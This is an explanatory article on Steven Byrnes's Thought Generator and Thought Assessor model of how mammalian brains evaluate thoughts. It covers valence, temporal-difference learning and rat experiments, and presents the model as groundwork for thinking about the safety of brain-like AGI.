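# Steven Byrnes's Thought Generator and Thought Assessor model of brain-like AGI

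## What is the model, and what happens to a single thought in it?

The Thought Generator and Thought Assessor model is a hypothesis about how the brains of humans and other mammals decide what to think and do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, published it in 2022. In the model, the cortex produces a thought, a set of learned predictors assesses it, and mostly innate circuits deep in the brain use those assessments to judge whether the thought is good or bad. A thought judged good continues and can drive behavior, while one judged bad fades and another replaces it. Engineers may one day build brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and decides on principles similar to the brain's, and Byrnes developed the model to work out beforehand what would motivate such a system.

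Byrnes has a physics doctorate from UC Berkeley, according to the Foresight Institute's profile, *Steven Byrnes*. He worked as a physicist at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory in the Boston area, from 2015 to 2021, and moved into AGI safety research in March 2021, according to his website. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute. His series of 15 posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where much AI safety research first appears. It aims to bring readers with no background up to the field's unsolved problems. Posts 2 to 7 cover neuroscience, and the rest apply it to AGI. The model is in posts 5 and 6. Post 5 introduces the predictors, and post 6 connects them to the cortex and completes the feedback loop.

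Byrnes has since revised both posts substantially. In July 2024 he redrew the diagrams, removed neuroanatomy he had come to think was wrong, and renamed the central signal from "reward" to "valence". In January 2026 he revised the whole series, as *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) describes. That June he revised the sixth post again, rewriting its treatment of "higher" desires and explaining his use of "model-based". Discussions from 2022 and 2023 may therefore use labels that no longer match the text.

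### Reward, value, actor, critic

The model's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a score set by a reward function. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the last move. Because this reward gives little guidance during a long game, a program of this kind also learns a value function, which estimates how well things will go from here. Engineers often divide the work between an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which estimates value. The actor learns to favor whatever the critic rates highly. The learning is model-based if the program also has a model of the world in which it can try out moves before making them.

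In reinforcement learning terms, Byrnes's Thought Generator is both the actor and the model, and one of the Thought Assessors is the critic. The other Thought Assessors predict other things, such as tears or goosebumps, which is why Byrnes described a value function with many dimensions in the notice that closed the series. He doubts that the brain fits the textbook definition of a reinforcement learner. In textbooks, reward usually depends on the state of the world and the action taken, but a brain's rewards also depend on what the animal is thinking. For example, a person sitting still can feel miserable by imagining something.

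### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes's third post, *Two subsystems* (2022), divides the brain into parts that must learn before they are useful and parts that work from birth. The first group, the Learning Subsystem, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up over 90 percent of the human brain by volume. The second, the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

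Byrnes likens the contents of the Steering Subsystem to "business logic", programmers' term for code that implements specific practical rules. One rule raises goosebumps when the animal is cold. Another responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility and growth. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark blob overhead, which usually means a bird, connects directly to a circuit for running away. The Steering Subsystem also sends training signals up to the Learning Subsystem, which is how it gets its name. Different signals can produce very different animals from similar learning systems. In Byrnes's admittedly oversimplified example, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in the fall.

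On Byrnes's account, the cortex and brainstem evolved side by side. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had a simple forerunner of the cortex and a brainstem to train it. His model can sound similar to the "triune brain" theory, which he calls rubbish. That theory, from the 1960s and 70s and now discredited, described a lizard brain wrapped in newer layers.

The division rests on a hypothesis that Byrnes defends in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022). It holds that at the start of life, signals from the cortex, striatum and cerebellum are no more likely to help the organism than random signals. These regions start out like a neural network with random weights, or an empty memory. This is a narrower claim than the "blank slate", because genes still specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the rates at which different areas learn. Byrnes would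 say that even a cortex running 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places learns from scratch. The hypothesis also doesn't favor nurture over nature. He imagines a bird that hatches with an innate standard for good song in its brainstem but no knowledge of how to produce it. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, and anyone would call the resulting skill instinctive, though it is learned.

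Neuroscientists have not settled whether the cortex learns from scratch, and Byrnes says most have never posed the question in these terms. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who endorsed the idea in an interview, as an ally. Jeff Hawkins, who writes about an "old brain" and a "new brain", broadly agrees. Byrnes lists evolved modularity theorists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as opponents, because they hold that natural selection built specialized mental machinery into the mind. People who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" also disagree with him, since they picture the newborn cortex as a network that evolution has already trained. Byrnes calls this lineup a caricature, and he is guessing what most of the people in it would say.

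The most direct evidence comes from newborns. Morton and Johnson concluded in 1991 that newborns perceive and move mainly by means of circuits below the cortex. Blumberg and Adolph went further in 2023, arguing that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. Byrnes's hypothesis predicts this, but so does the alternative that the cortex has an innate module that matures late, as teeth do. Clever behavior in young infants is just as hard to interpret as evidence against the hypothesis, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Researchers have also argued for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, or also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

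Byrnes also argues from wiring. The adult cerebellum contains some 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in a great many combinations, and it is hard to see how a genome of under one gigabyte could specify each connection. If the fine wiring is random, the cells downstream must learn how to use these mixed signals before they can do anything useful with them. This argument is persuasive for the cerebellum but less so for the cortex, where many areas have such a mixing layer but others do not. For the cortex, he relies more on its uniformity. If all of it runs roughly one algorithm, and adults use it for both vision and language, then learning must account for the difference. The premise that the cortex is uniform is disputed. Byrnes writes that he is most convinced by having spent years explaining findings in neuroscience and psychology on the assumption that these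 regions depend on learning, without reaching a dead end. Other people will find this evidence hard to check.

### What innate circuits cannot read

If the hypothesis holds, it creates a problem. Everything a person knows about debt, popularity or soy sauce lies in connections that formed during that person's life, in neurons that differ from one head to the next. No gene can specify a wire from "the debt neurons" to a circuit for dread, because those neurons have no fixed address, and many people who have ever lived had no concept of debt at all. Yet the thought of an unpaid bill can turn the stomach. Somehow innate circuits react to concepts that they have no means of recognizing. (Were Pinker's side right, and some concepts did have an innate place in the cortex, genes could wire to those directly and the problem would shrink.)

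In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires, even though nothing in the hypothalamus represents "scientist" or "admiration". He considers Byrnes's explanation of how this can happen the most surprising part of the theory. He finds some support for the theory in recent neuroscience but calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

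Byrnes proposes that the brain has perhaps hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (2022), the fifth post, places them mostly in the striatum and neighboring regions, including part of the amygdala. Each one takes cortical activity as input and predicts one Steering Subsystem signal, such as the signal for goosebumps or for releasing the stress hormone cortisol. Together, the predictions about one thought make up its scorecard. The scorecard has the same entries in every member of the species, so innate circuits can connect to them even though the thoughts that score high on a given entry vary from person to person.

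Byrnes told a reader that the scorecard's categories are innate but the grading is learned. He compared it to a school report on which every pupil gets a grade for math and a grade for English, but nobody gets one for debt. A teaching assistant, who stands for a Thought Assessor, starts out giving math grades at random and improves because the professor, who stands for the Steering Subsystem, steps in whenever a grade is badly off. The professor can't read the pupils' work, but Byrnes says the professor only has to know the right grade afterward. For example, once an electric shock has arrived, a simple innate circuit can register that fear was the correct forecast, and the predictor for freezing in fear is corrected.

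### From candy to verdict

In the model, a thought such as "I'm going to eat candy right now" goes through six steps, though in the brain they would all run at once and continuously.

A thought starts in the Thought Generator, which selects it from the vast number it could produce. The senses and existing knowledge limit the options. Someone at a desk in Boston generally cannot think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar, though they can imagine it, which is a different thought. A bad itch also makes it hard to think of anything else. Many options still remain, and what has gone well before influences the choice among them, which this time is candy.

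Next, the Thought Assessors score the thought. The one that predicts sweet tastes gives a high reading even with no candy in sight, because the thought alone is enough to trigger it. Byrnes also gives the example of kittens shivering in the rain. The neurons that represent the kittens help a person recognize such a scene and reason about it, but they also send input to the Assessor that predicts crying, so just imagining the kittens can bring on tears.

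In the third step, the outputs form the scorecard, which keeps almost none of the thought's content. The hypothalamus and brainstem receive something like a row of numbers, not a plan or a picture of a candy bar. Here the numbers indicate that a sweet taste is likely and pain is unlikely. The valence guess, which predicts whether the thought will turn out to be good or bad overall, is favorable.

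Fourth, the Steering Subsystem applies its innate rules to those numbers and to its own information about things like pain and the body's energy reserves. The same scorecard can therefore lead to different results in a hungry person and in someone who has just eaten a large lunch. Part of the result goes to the body as hormones and reflexes. Another part is valence, a single signal for whether the thought is good or bad overall. The innate circuits either use the valence guess as the valence or replace it with their own value.

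Valence then travels back to the cortex and determines what happens to the thought. If it is very positive, the thought strengthens and stays, and it begins to move muscles and call up further thoughts, perhaps about which drawer the candy is in. If it is very negative, the thought drops out at once and the Thought Generator produces another. Byrnes calls this a re-roll, a term from board games.

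The sixth step is learning. The Thought Assessors adjust their predictions toward the signals that the Steering Subsystem sent. The Thought Generator becomes more likely to produce thoughts like those that brought positive valence, and it keeps learning to predict upcoming sensory input.

The Steering Subsystem never understands that the thought was about candy. Byrnes gives an odder example, in which the cortex produces the thought "I am going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem." The predictors reduce it to a scorecard, the innate rules run, and the valence may well be positive. Byrnes suggests thinking of the two subsystems as gears in one machine, not as agents with plans against each other, so a positive valence would not mean that the Learning Subsystem had outwitted the Steering Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem has no picture of the future to defend, and the Learning Subsystem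 cannot hold on to a thought without valence to sustain it.

Byrnes objects for the same reason to treating the Learning Subsystem as the true self and the Steering Subsystem as a source of base urges. A hunger striker may feel that the wish for freedom is "me" and the wish for food is an intrusion. In the model, both wishes trace back to innate drives, and the striker's sense of which one is "me" doesn't show how they map onto the two subsystems. Byrnes concedes that it is much harder to say which innate drive could make someone starve for freedom.

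### Cave or reef

So far the model explains how a brain judges one thought, but choosing requires comparing at least two. In one familiar account, the options compete simultaneously. In *The Hungry Brain*, Stephan Guyenet describes how this works in the lamprey, a primitive fish. Separate regions of the forerunner of its cortex compete for control of the muscles, one to track prey and another to flee, until the striatum selects one. Byrnes accepts that something like this happens while a single thought is forming, but adds that the brain also compares thoughts in sequence. For example, a person thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café instead, and keeps the better of the two thoughts.

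Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary ancient fish swimming home to its cave. It comes to a fork in the kelp, where the right path leads to a reef with food. Its current thought is roughly "I am swimming left to my cave." When it sees the other path, a new thought replaces that one, "I am swimming right and going to the reef." The Thought Assessors and Steering Subsystem evaluate the new thought like any other. If its valence is worse than the old plan's, it disappears, the old plan returns, and the fish continues to its cave, perhaps with a slight twitch to the right that a careful observer could notice. If its valence is better, the new thought stays and the fish turns right.

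Byrnes argues that the cave and the reef can't be considered at the same moment because a thought is a pattern spread across practically the whole cortex, so two thoughts would need the same neurons to be in different states. He compares the cortex to a Hopfield network, a simple artificial memory that can store many patterns but settles into only one at a time. He also suggests that discarding a thought when valence falls may have evolved as a much more elaborate version of how some bacteria navigate. These bacteria swim straight ahead and occasionally tumble into a random new direction, tumbling less often while conditions are improving.

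The fish example is invented, but there is related evidence from rats. In 2007 Johnson and Redish recorded from neurons in the hippocampus, a region that tracks an animal's location, while rats stood at a fork in a maze. The activity represented one route ahead and then the other, as if the animal were imagining each in turn. Byrnes also cites Herd and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that decisions involve this sort of serial comparison, though he thinks introspection is enough to make the case. The rat recordings support the claim that options can come up one after another. They don't show whether a valence signal from the hypothalamus or brainstem gets rid of the losing option, which is the part of the claim specific to Byrnes.

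For the purposes of the series, Byrnes defines a thought as "whatever the cortex is doing". He gave this definition to a reader who asked whether the word covered only the conscious contents of the mind, which come one at a time, and why thoughts can't compete in parallel below consciousness if urges can. The black border of a laptop screen is part of the current thought even when its owner pays it no attention, because it occupies a small patch of cortex that the predictors can still use. At a given moment the cortex might be 95 percent one stable pattern and 5 percent weak local activity, some of which may spread within a tenth of a second or so and displace the previous pattern.

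Defining a thought as everything the cortex is doing at a given moment is convenient, but it makes "one thought at a time" true by definition. The claim that could be false is that small pools of neurons can explore rival options in parallel only briefly, and that the cortex as a whole has room for just one large stable pattern. Byrnes accepts that some local parallel exploration happens, but doubts that it gets very far before one option has to win.

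## How do the Thought Assessors learn, and what supports the account?

Byrnes builds each Thought Assessor from a simpler learning circuit called a short-term predictor, which learns to predict a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. For example, if a ball often hits a golfer in the face half a second after someone shouts "Fore!", the golfer soon starts to flinch at the shout. The circuit's output is the command to flinch, and a supervisor signal arrives afterward that shows what the output should have been. The circuit also receives context signals, which can be anything that might help it predict, such as the sound of the shout or the knowledge that this is a golf course. In the simplest version, the circuit finds the context signals that tend to fire shortly before the supervisor signal and strengthens their connections to the output.

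The Thought Assessors use supervised learning, which is faster than reinforcement learning because the training signal gives the right answer, while a reward only indicates how good the last attempt was. The brain can use supervised learning only where the right answer becomes available later. For example, a blow to the face shows that the person should have flinched, but a mathematician whose proof fails gets no comparable signal showing which step would have been right.

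Byrnes describes the learning rule in words, with 0.3 seconds as an example of how far ahead the predictor looks. In symbols, let V(t) be the output for the context at time t, S the supervisor signal, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each moment,

V(t) changes by α × [S(t + 0.3) − V(t)].

### The sweater upstairs

A person sitting downstairs feels cold, thinks of a sweater in a bedroom drawer, and climbs the stairs to get it. The pleasure of putting it on is 30 seconds away, much too far ahead for a short-term predictor to explain why the person keeps climbing. Byrnes's solution is to use the predictor's own output as its supervisory signal most of the time.

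A switch in the Steering Subsystem controls this. When the sweater goes on, innate circuits for warmth and touch register that something good has happened, and they set the valence to a value of their own, R. This is override mode. On the stairs those circuits have no evidence either way, so the switch stays in defer-to-predictor mode and the valence is simply a copy of the valence guess. The guess for "I'm going to put on my sweater" is positive, so the valence is positive too, and the person keeps walking. The learning rule now has two forms:

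- Override mode: V(t) changes by α × [R − V(t)].
- Defer-to-predictor mode: V(t) changes by α × [V(t + 0.3) − V(t)].

The second is a version of temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that corrects each estimate using the one that follows it. Learning settles once the errors average zero. Just before an override, this means V equals the expected value of R, and at every earlier moment, V equals the expected value of V 0.3 seconds later. So the guesses at the foot of the stairs, halfway up and at the drawer all equal the expected pleasure of the sweater. The predictor therefore comes to output the expected value of the next override, however distant. Byrnes calls this loop a long-term predictor.

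For example, if the next override has a 70 percent chance of being +10 and a 30 percent chance of being −5, the guess settles at (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 5) = 5.5. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting guess of 0, three overrides of +10 move the guess to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75.

One reader of Byrnes's fifth post asked why the predictor would start so early, since any steady output matches itself in defer-to-predictor mode and the circuit could output anything until just before the override. A late jump would be an error, because the new output immediately becomes the standard for the old one. Earlier outputs don't correct later ones in this way. If the person remembers on the stairs that the sweater is in the wash, the predictor's output falls, and the lower output corrects the earlier, higher one.

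In textbook temporal difference learning, corrections travel backward only one step per attempt. With steps of 0.3 seconds, learning to plan a vacation a month ahead would take about ten million vacations. In Byrnes's account, the brain avoids this problem because the idea of the plan stays active throughout. The neurons that represent "I'm going to put on my sweater" are firing at the foot of the stairs and still firing at the drawer. When the override raises the predictor's response to that idea, it raises the response wherever the idea occurs, so a single experience can be enough. This works only if the Thought Generator already has a concept that spans the whole interval. In a creature that could not hold a plan in mind, the correction would have to move backward one step at a time.

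Byrnes takes a real-life example from the psychiatrist David Burns. As a high school student who was afraid of heights, Burns stood on top of a 12-foot ladder while a teacher waited below. His terror lasted for perhaps 15 minutes, then suddenly vanished for good. On Byrnes's reading, the fear predictors kept producing the same output because their context hardly changed. Byrnes thinks that after a long alarm in which nothing happened, an innate circuit forced heart rate and stress hormones back to normal, and that this override contradicted the predictors and retrained them. The story fits the circuit well, but it is one man's recollection, and nobody measured his brainstem activity.

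A thought can lead to an override without any event in the outside world. Someone lying in bed can remember something funny and laugh, and Byrnes holds that laughter triggers a positive override of valence. The innate circuit for laughter takes its input partly from other Thought Assessors, which are responding to the memory.

### The next reward or all of them

Textbook value functions estimate the sum of all future rewards, usually giving distant ones less weight. Byrnes's circuit estimates only the next override. For AlphaGo the two differ only in terminology, because a game has a single reward, at the end. The textbook version counts every earlier move as a reward of zero, while Byrnes's version counts those moves as having no reward at all, so the next override is the final result.

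The two versions assign different values to a stubbed toe. Suppose the pain scores −1 for every second it lasts. Ignoring any discount for delay, a sum makes 20 seconds of pain worth −20 and 40 seconds worth −40, while the next override is −1 in both cases. Byrnes says that he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and that five minutes later he couldn't say which was which. He connects this to the peak-end rule, the finding that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. This is modest evidence, because how people remember pain may differ from what their predictors learned while it lasted. Byrnes also concedes that either version could imitate the other if the reward function depended on the current value estimate. He thinks the brain is much closer to the switch than to the sum, but doesn't consider the choice important to the overall model.

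The contents of a thought also explain how an animal that predicts only the next reward can act with foresight. Byrnes imagines a jelly bean that tastes good but will cause a monster to bite off the eater's arm tomorrow. He argues that people would refuse it because they would be thinking about tomorrow when they considered eating it, and that thought as a whole has a bad valence.

In June 2026 Byrnes proposed that the basic circuit's learning rate briefly drops to zero when something unexpected seizes the animal's attention. He calls the result "TD learning with sporadic power outages". For example, someone doing math homework might be wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation when a phone alarm sounds, and their next thought is about leaving for an appointment. Without a pause, the basic rule would correct the value of the square-root idea toward the value of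 the appointment, although the alarm has no bearing on the algebra. The pauses would also help explain how people can make progress on a plan, turn to something else and later return to it with their motivation intact. Byrnes suggests that cholinergic interneurons in the striatum produce the pauses.

### Can the loop run wild?

Another reader noticed a gap in the argument that the predictor's output must hold steady. If the output is compared with the predictor's own output 0.3 seconds later, then any pattern that repeats every 0.3 seconds gives an error of zero, whether it is a wave or a constant. Byrnes agreed, but replied that the predictor computes its output from its context and the strengths of its connections. With the context fixed, the output can change only if the connections change, and they change too slowly to sustain such a rhythm.

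The reader still objected that real neurons can fire rhythmically under constant input, and that slow learning has its own drawback, since overrides may be rare and people often learn from very few examples. Byrnes answered that a brief event can have a longer effect because the brain replays important memories, and that a slowly trained predictor can still react quickly once it has learned. The reader also wondered whether epileptic seizures might be this kind of feedback. Byrnes thought not, since seizures have many causes and can start in areas that, in his view, do no prediction of this sort. His reply makes runaway oscillation look unlikely, but he has only worked through the circuit in his head and writes that he never simulated it. He is optimistic that it behaves roughly as described, perhaps with some adjustments.

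Another exchange concerned the word "prediction". In one of Byrnes's toy examples, a predictor controls the release of digestive enzymes. Innate circuits override it to increase production when food arrives and too few enzymes are available, and to stop production when it has continued for a long time without a meal. A reader pointed out that the output partly causes the override it is supposed to predict, since releasing more enzymes makes a "stop" more likely. Byrnes replied with an example in which "stop" counts as 0 and "full production" as 10. An output of 2 leads to a "stop" 90 percent of the time, so the average override is 1 and the output drifts down. At 1.7, a "stop" comes 83 percent of the time, so the average override is also 1.7 and the output settles there. The output then correctly predicts the average override, which it helps cause. Byrnes kept the word but granted that it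 usually suggests passively forecasting an independent event.

In defer-to-predictor mode, the valence is a copy of the valence guess, so the Learning Subsystem determines whether a thought survives. When a reader suggested that the Steering Subsystem therefore contributes nothing in this mode, Byrnes said that this was basically right within the limits of the simplified model. He added that each signal has its own switch, so the brain can defer on valence while it overrides the signal for goosebumps. He also doubts that the real switch is all-or-nothing, and expects something more like a weighted average. Even when the guess is copied, earlier overrides have helped train it. The Steering Subsystem's innate circuits can also still override the guess at the moment of decision, and Byrnes's main example of this comes from an experiment on rats.

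### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a cue for something disgusting could become attractive before experience gave the animal any reason to like it. They trained 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever emerged from the wall with a distinctive sound. A tube then delivered a 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

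After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the signals of severe sodium deficiency, which the animals had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without delivering any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any previous day, though salt that strong had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Several days later, once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever became partly repulsive again.

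A value function that only stores past outcomes cannot explain this, because every past outcome of the salt lever was bad. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, explains it with two Thought Assessors. One guesses valence, and its guess is negative because of the rat's training. The other predicts the taste of salt, and its prediction is the same whether or not the rat needs salt. The Steering Subsystem has an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, so when a salt-deficient rat predicts salt, the Steering Subsystem overrides the negative guess with a positive valence. The rat needs no new learning, because its innate circuits respond differently to the same prediction when it lacks salt.

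Byrnes compares this with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seems to contradict it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers later tested them thirsty, with both devices disconnected, the rats favored neither one. Only rats that had previously consumed the sugar water and pellets while thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Byrnes suggests that predictions of bodily events such as tasting or drinking fade quickly with delay and distraction, while the valence guess extends much further into the future. In the salt experiment, the salt followed its cue immediately, whereas these rats had to walk to a dispenser for the sugar water. If Byrnes is right, the thirsty rats' innate circuits never received the prediction that would have made pressing the lever more appealing.

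Balleine's earlier work supports this explanation. Rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but they did not open the flap in front of the food. Being full stopped only the last step before eating. Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily, where he ate watermelon and later drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he set out for more watermelon and felt sick only when he got close to the stalls. In January 2026 Byrnes added that his account of delay was oversimplified, since after gagging on the fruit Dickinson would presumably have felt queasy at the idea of it.

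But the salt result has other explanations. Robinson and Berridge attribute it to incentive salience, the pull that a cue exerts on an animal. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, multiplies or shifts a cue's learned value by a factor that depends on the current state of the body. The factor has no effect when that state is the same as in training, but in a new state it can turn a negative value positive. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, distinguish stored values from values that an animal calculates when needed from its knowledge of the world. The animal could have recalculated the salt cue's value from its memory of how salt tastes. A 2023 paper, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, adds a drive to an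 ordinary reinforcement learner to track how far the body is from its ideal state. Each of these theories makes value depend on present need, so the experiment cannot show that the correction takes place in the hypothalamus or brainstem, as Byrnes proposes.

Robinson and Berridge looked for brain changes using Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. In separate rats, the combination of cue and salt appetite produced the largest increase in Fos in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum where Byrnes places some of his Thought Assessors. Fos was also higher in the lateral hypothalamus with salt appetite alone, but the increase was not statistically significant. Measuring Fos also cannot distinguish a prediction of salt from a decision to approach it.

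Byrnes is not certain that an override was involved. Ordinary rats may sometimes run slightly low on salt, and their feed may taste faintly salty. The valence guess could have learned from such moments that salt is good when the body needs it, and then applied that to the lever. He considers this less likely but worth checking. He has also changed his mind about the experiment before. His earlier post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, now has a notice that it contains "lots of mistakes and confusions".

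### Looking for the circuit in the brain

Byrnes proposes that most short-term predictors in the striatum and its neighboring regions are groups of medium spiny neurons, the striatum's main cell type. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, carry the supervisor signal to them, or something closely related such as the error. The Assessor that guesses valence takes up a large share of this tissue, perhaps 20 percent in rodents. Dozens to hundreds of other Assessors, for things like cortisol or freezing, would each occupy a tiny patch.

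If this arrangement is right, the amygdala should contain many small cell groups with genetically determined wiring, each with its own targets and supervisor. Lischinsky, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptionally defined amygdala subpopulations play distinct roles in innate social behaviors*, found that two groups of cells in the medial amygdala of male mice, which come from different embryonic lineages, respond differently and have different functions in social behavior. That fits the prediction, but two groups are far fewer than dozens, and their separate roles do not establish that either learns from a dedicated supervisor. Byrnes also cites a 2008 description by Heimer and colleagues of the tangled outputs of this part of the brain. He would expect such tangling if hundreds of cell groups connected to hundreds of targets, but many other designs would also produce it.

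The dopamine evidence is more specific. If dopamine only signaled that things were going better than expected, a painful shock should not cause a burst of it. But on Byrnes's account, a shock also corrects the Assessor for freezing, so the dopamine neurons that supervise that Assessor should respond. In 2020, Verharen and colleagues reviewed dopamine neurons that burst during unpleasant events. Byrnes finds that four of the five regions these neurons supply contain Assessors of this kind, and he has a separate explanation for the fifth, the tail of the striatum. Later work also supports regional differences in dopamine signals. *Stimulation of VTA dopamine inputs to LH upregulates orexin neuronal activity* (2024) notes that dopamine responses in the amygdala and medial prefrontal cortex occur mainly to unpleasant stimuli. *Presynaptic Mu Opioid Receptors Suppress the Functional Connectivity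 of Ventral Tegmental Area* (2025) traced connections from three brain regions that respond to unpleasant events to dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain. Neither finding shows whether those neurons train predictors of particular bodily reactions.

Byrnes wrote that almost any correlation between a dopamine neuron and behavior was probably consistent with his theory. A reader objected that a good theory should rule some findings out, and Byrnes conceded that the passage had problems. He had been contrasting his model with a theory from the 1990s in which dopamine carried one signal. By his own account, no serious researcher still believes that theory, so doing better than it is only weak support for his own.

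When Byrnes revised the fifth post in July 2024, his biggest changes concerned this anatomy, and he wrote that he had been "really confused about lots of things in 2022". The computational neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw had persuaded him that one piece of evidence, a 2019 study of dopamine neurons by Engelhard and colleagues, had a different explanation. The learning rule stayed largely the same, partly because it never depended on which cells carry it out. In June 2026 Byrnes named a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues as probably the closest published match to his current view of the anatomy, though "definitely not a perfect match".

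Byrnes also draws support from fruit flies, which have an array of small learning modules that also appear to use dopamine as a supervisory signal. Some genetic evidence suggests that these modules and the mammalian forebrain share an evolutionary origin. He also points out that people cannot salivate or widen their pupils at will as they can wiggle a thumb, which makes sense if a separate supervisory signal trains each of those reactions. He does not claim decisive proof, and says that some parts of the account still confuse him.

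## How does reward become a goal, and does such an agent want reward?

Byrnes uses the example of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, to explain how reward becomes a goal. Two years after first tasting the cake, a person still wants another slice and drops hints to their family before a birthday. No gene could specify a desire for this particular cake, so the model has to explain how someone learns it.

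Before the first bite, the eater would have said that the cake would be good but felt little anticipation. Byrnes calls this missing anticipation a visceral expectation, which in his model is the output of the Thought Assessors. Once the cake is in the mouth, taste signals go to the cortex, which adds the taste to its model of the world, and to the medulla, part of the brainstem, where innate circuits combine the taste with information about the state of the body. These circuits start salivation, release hormones, change the heart rate, and override the valence guess with a much higher value. The Thought Assessors had predicted only a mild reaction. Because the idea "myself eating prinsesstårta" is active in the cortex at that moment, they learn to respond to it by predicting positive valence and the other reactions.

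Byrnes calls this adjustment "credit assignment". It turns a fixed rule about tastes into a response to the concept of cake, which the eater can think about even when no cake is present.

### What gets the credit

Byrnes gives this rule as a first approximation: "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit." Someone who wins a prize may end up feeling good about hard work or, if the rule goes wrong, about a pair of lucky underwear.

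Wiring also limits what each predictor can learn. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn the reverse pairings. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea receives input about tastes but little about sights and sounds. Learning also depends on timing. If a stranger punches someone who is thinking about last night's television, the victim shouldn't come to dread the show. Byrnes thinks the brain usually avoids this by moving attention to the pain before it assigns credit. That wouldn't work for nausea, because bad food takes hours to cause it. Instead, neurons that represent tastes stay in a special chemical state for several hours after they fire, which lets the brain link the nausea to the right meal.

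Credit assignment also favors whichever concept comes first. Once a concept predicts an outcome well, the prediction error disappears, so an equally good predictor that appears later gets little credit.

### From a taste to a phone call

A person can want cake without planning to get it. Byrnes describes a series of thoughts that starts with idly musing about cake, then moves to a possible plan, a firm decision, and finally a forkful on its way to the mouth. Each thought feels more "real" than the one before. He suggests imagining the same progression for asking a crush on a date and noticing how the heart speeds up.

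Less real thoughts often come just before more real ones, and the most real thoughts often come just before the event itself. The learning rule described earlier adjusts each valence guess toward the next one, so it learns this pattern. Byrnes thinks people learn it very early in life and apply it to everything they later come to want. As soon as prinsesstårta has positive valence, thinking idly about it seems slightly good, a workable plan seems better, and carrying out the plan seems better still. Valence rises with each step toward the cake and falls with each step away, so the Thought Generator tends to settle on thoughts that lead to eating it.

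The other Thought Assessors can interfere. Suppose the eater feels sick while phoning a bakery to order a cake for next week. The scorecard indicates that this thought leads to eating, and the Steering Subsystem responds with some negative valence, even though the nausea will be gone by next week. The eater may order anyway because the valence guess is high enough, or because of a new thought about being a sensible person who plans ahead. Byrnes thinks these other predictors somewhat influence long-term plans in humans, though probably not in rats.

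In an earlier version of this account, a thought's valence depended on how strongly it activated the concept of eating the cake. Eli Tyre, a reader, pointed out that this gets some cases backward. Vividly imagining the cake activates the concept far more than looking up a cash machine on a map to buy eggs and milk for baking one, but the errand is much more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that people can tell when they are fantasizing, so the cortex must contain some signal that separates fantasies from workable plans, and the predictors can learn to use it. Fantasies would keep a little positive valence because they sometimes lead to plans and because an enjoyable fantasy can itself trigger a reward.

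In January 2026 Byrnes rewrote the passage and no longer takes a position on what makes a thought "real", except that strength of activation is only part of it. This answers Tyre's objection, but it makes the account of planning depend on a signal that nobody has identified. Another reader asked why people don't drift from one pleasant thought to another, say from cake to lying under a weighted blanket. Byrnes answered that the pleasure of a blanket comes mostly at the moment of getting under it, so the thought of lying there doesn't hold attention for long.

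### Wanting cake and wanting reward

On this account, people can only want things they have concepts for. A reader asked whether someone who loves two kinds of cat already likes a third kind they have never come across. Byrnes said no, and suggested asking a woman whether she already liked her boyfriend a year before she knew he existed.

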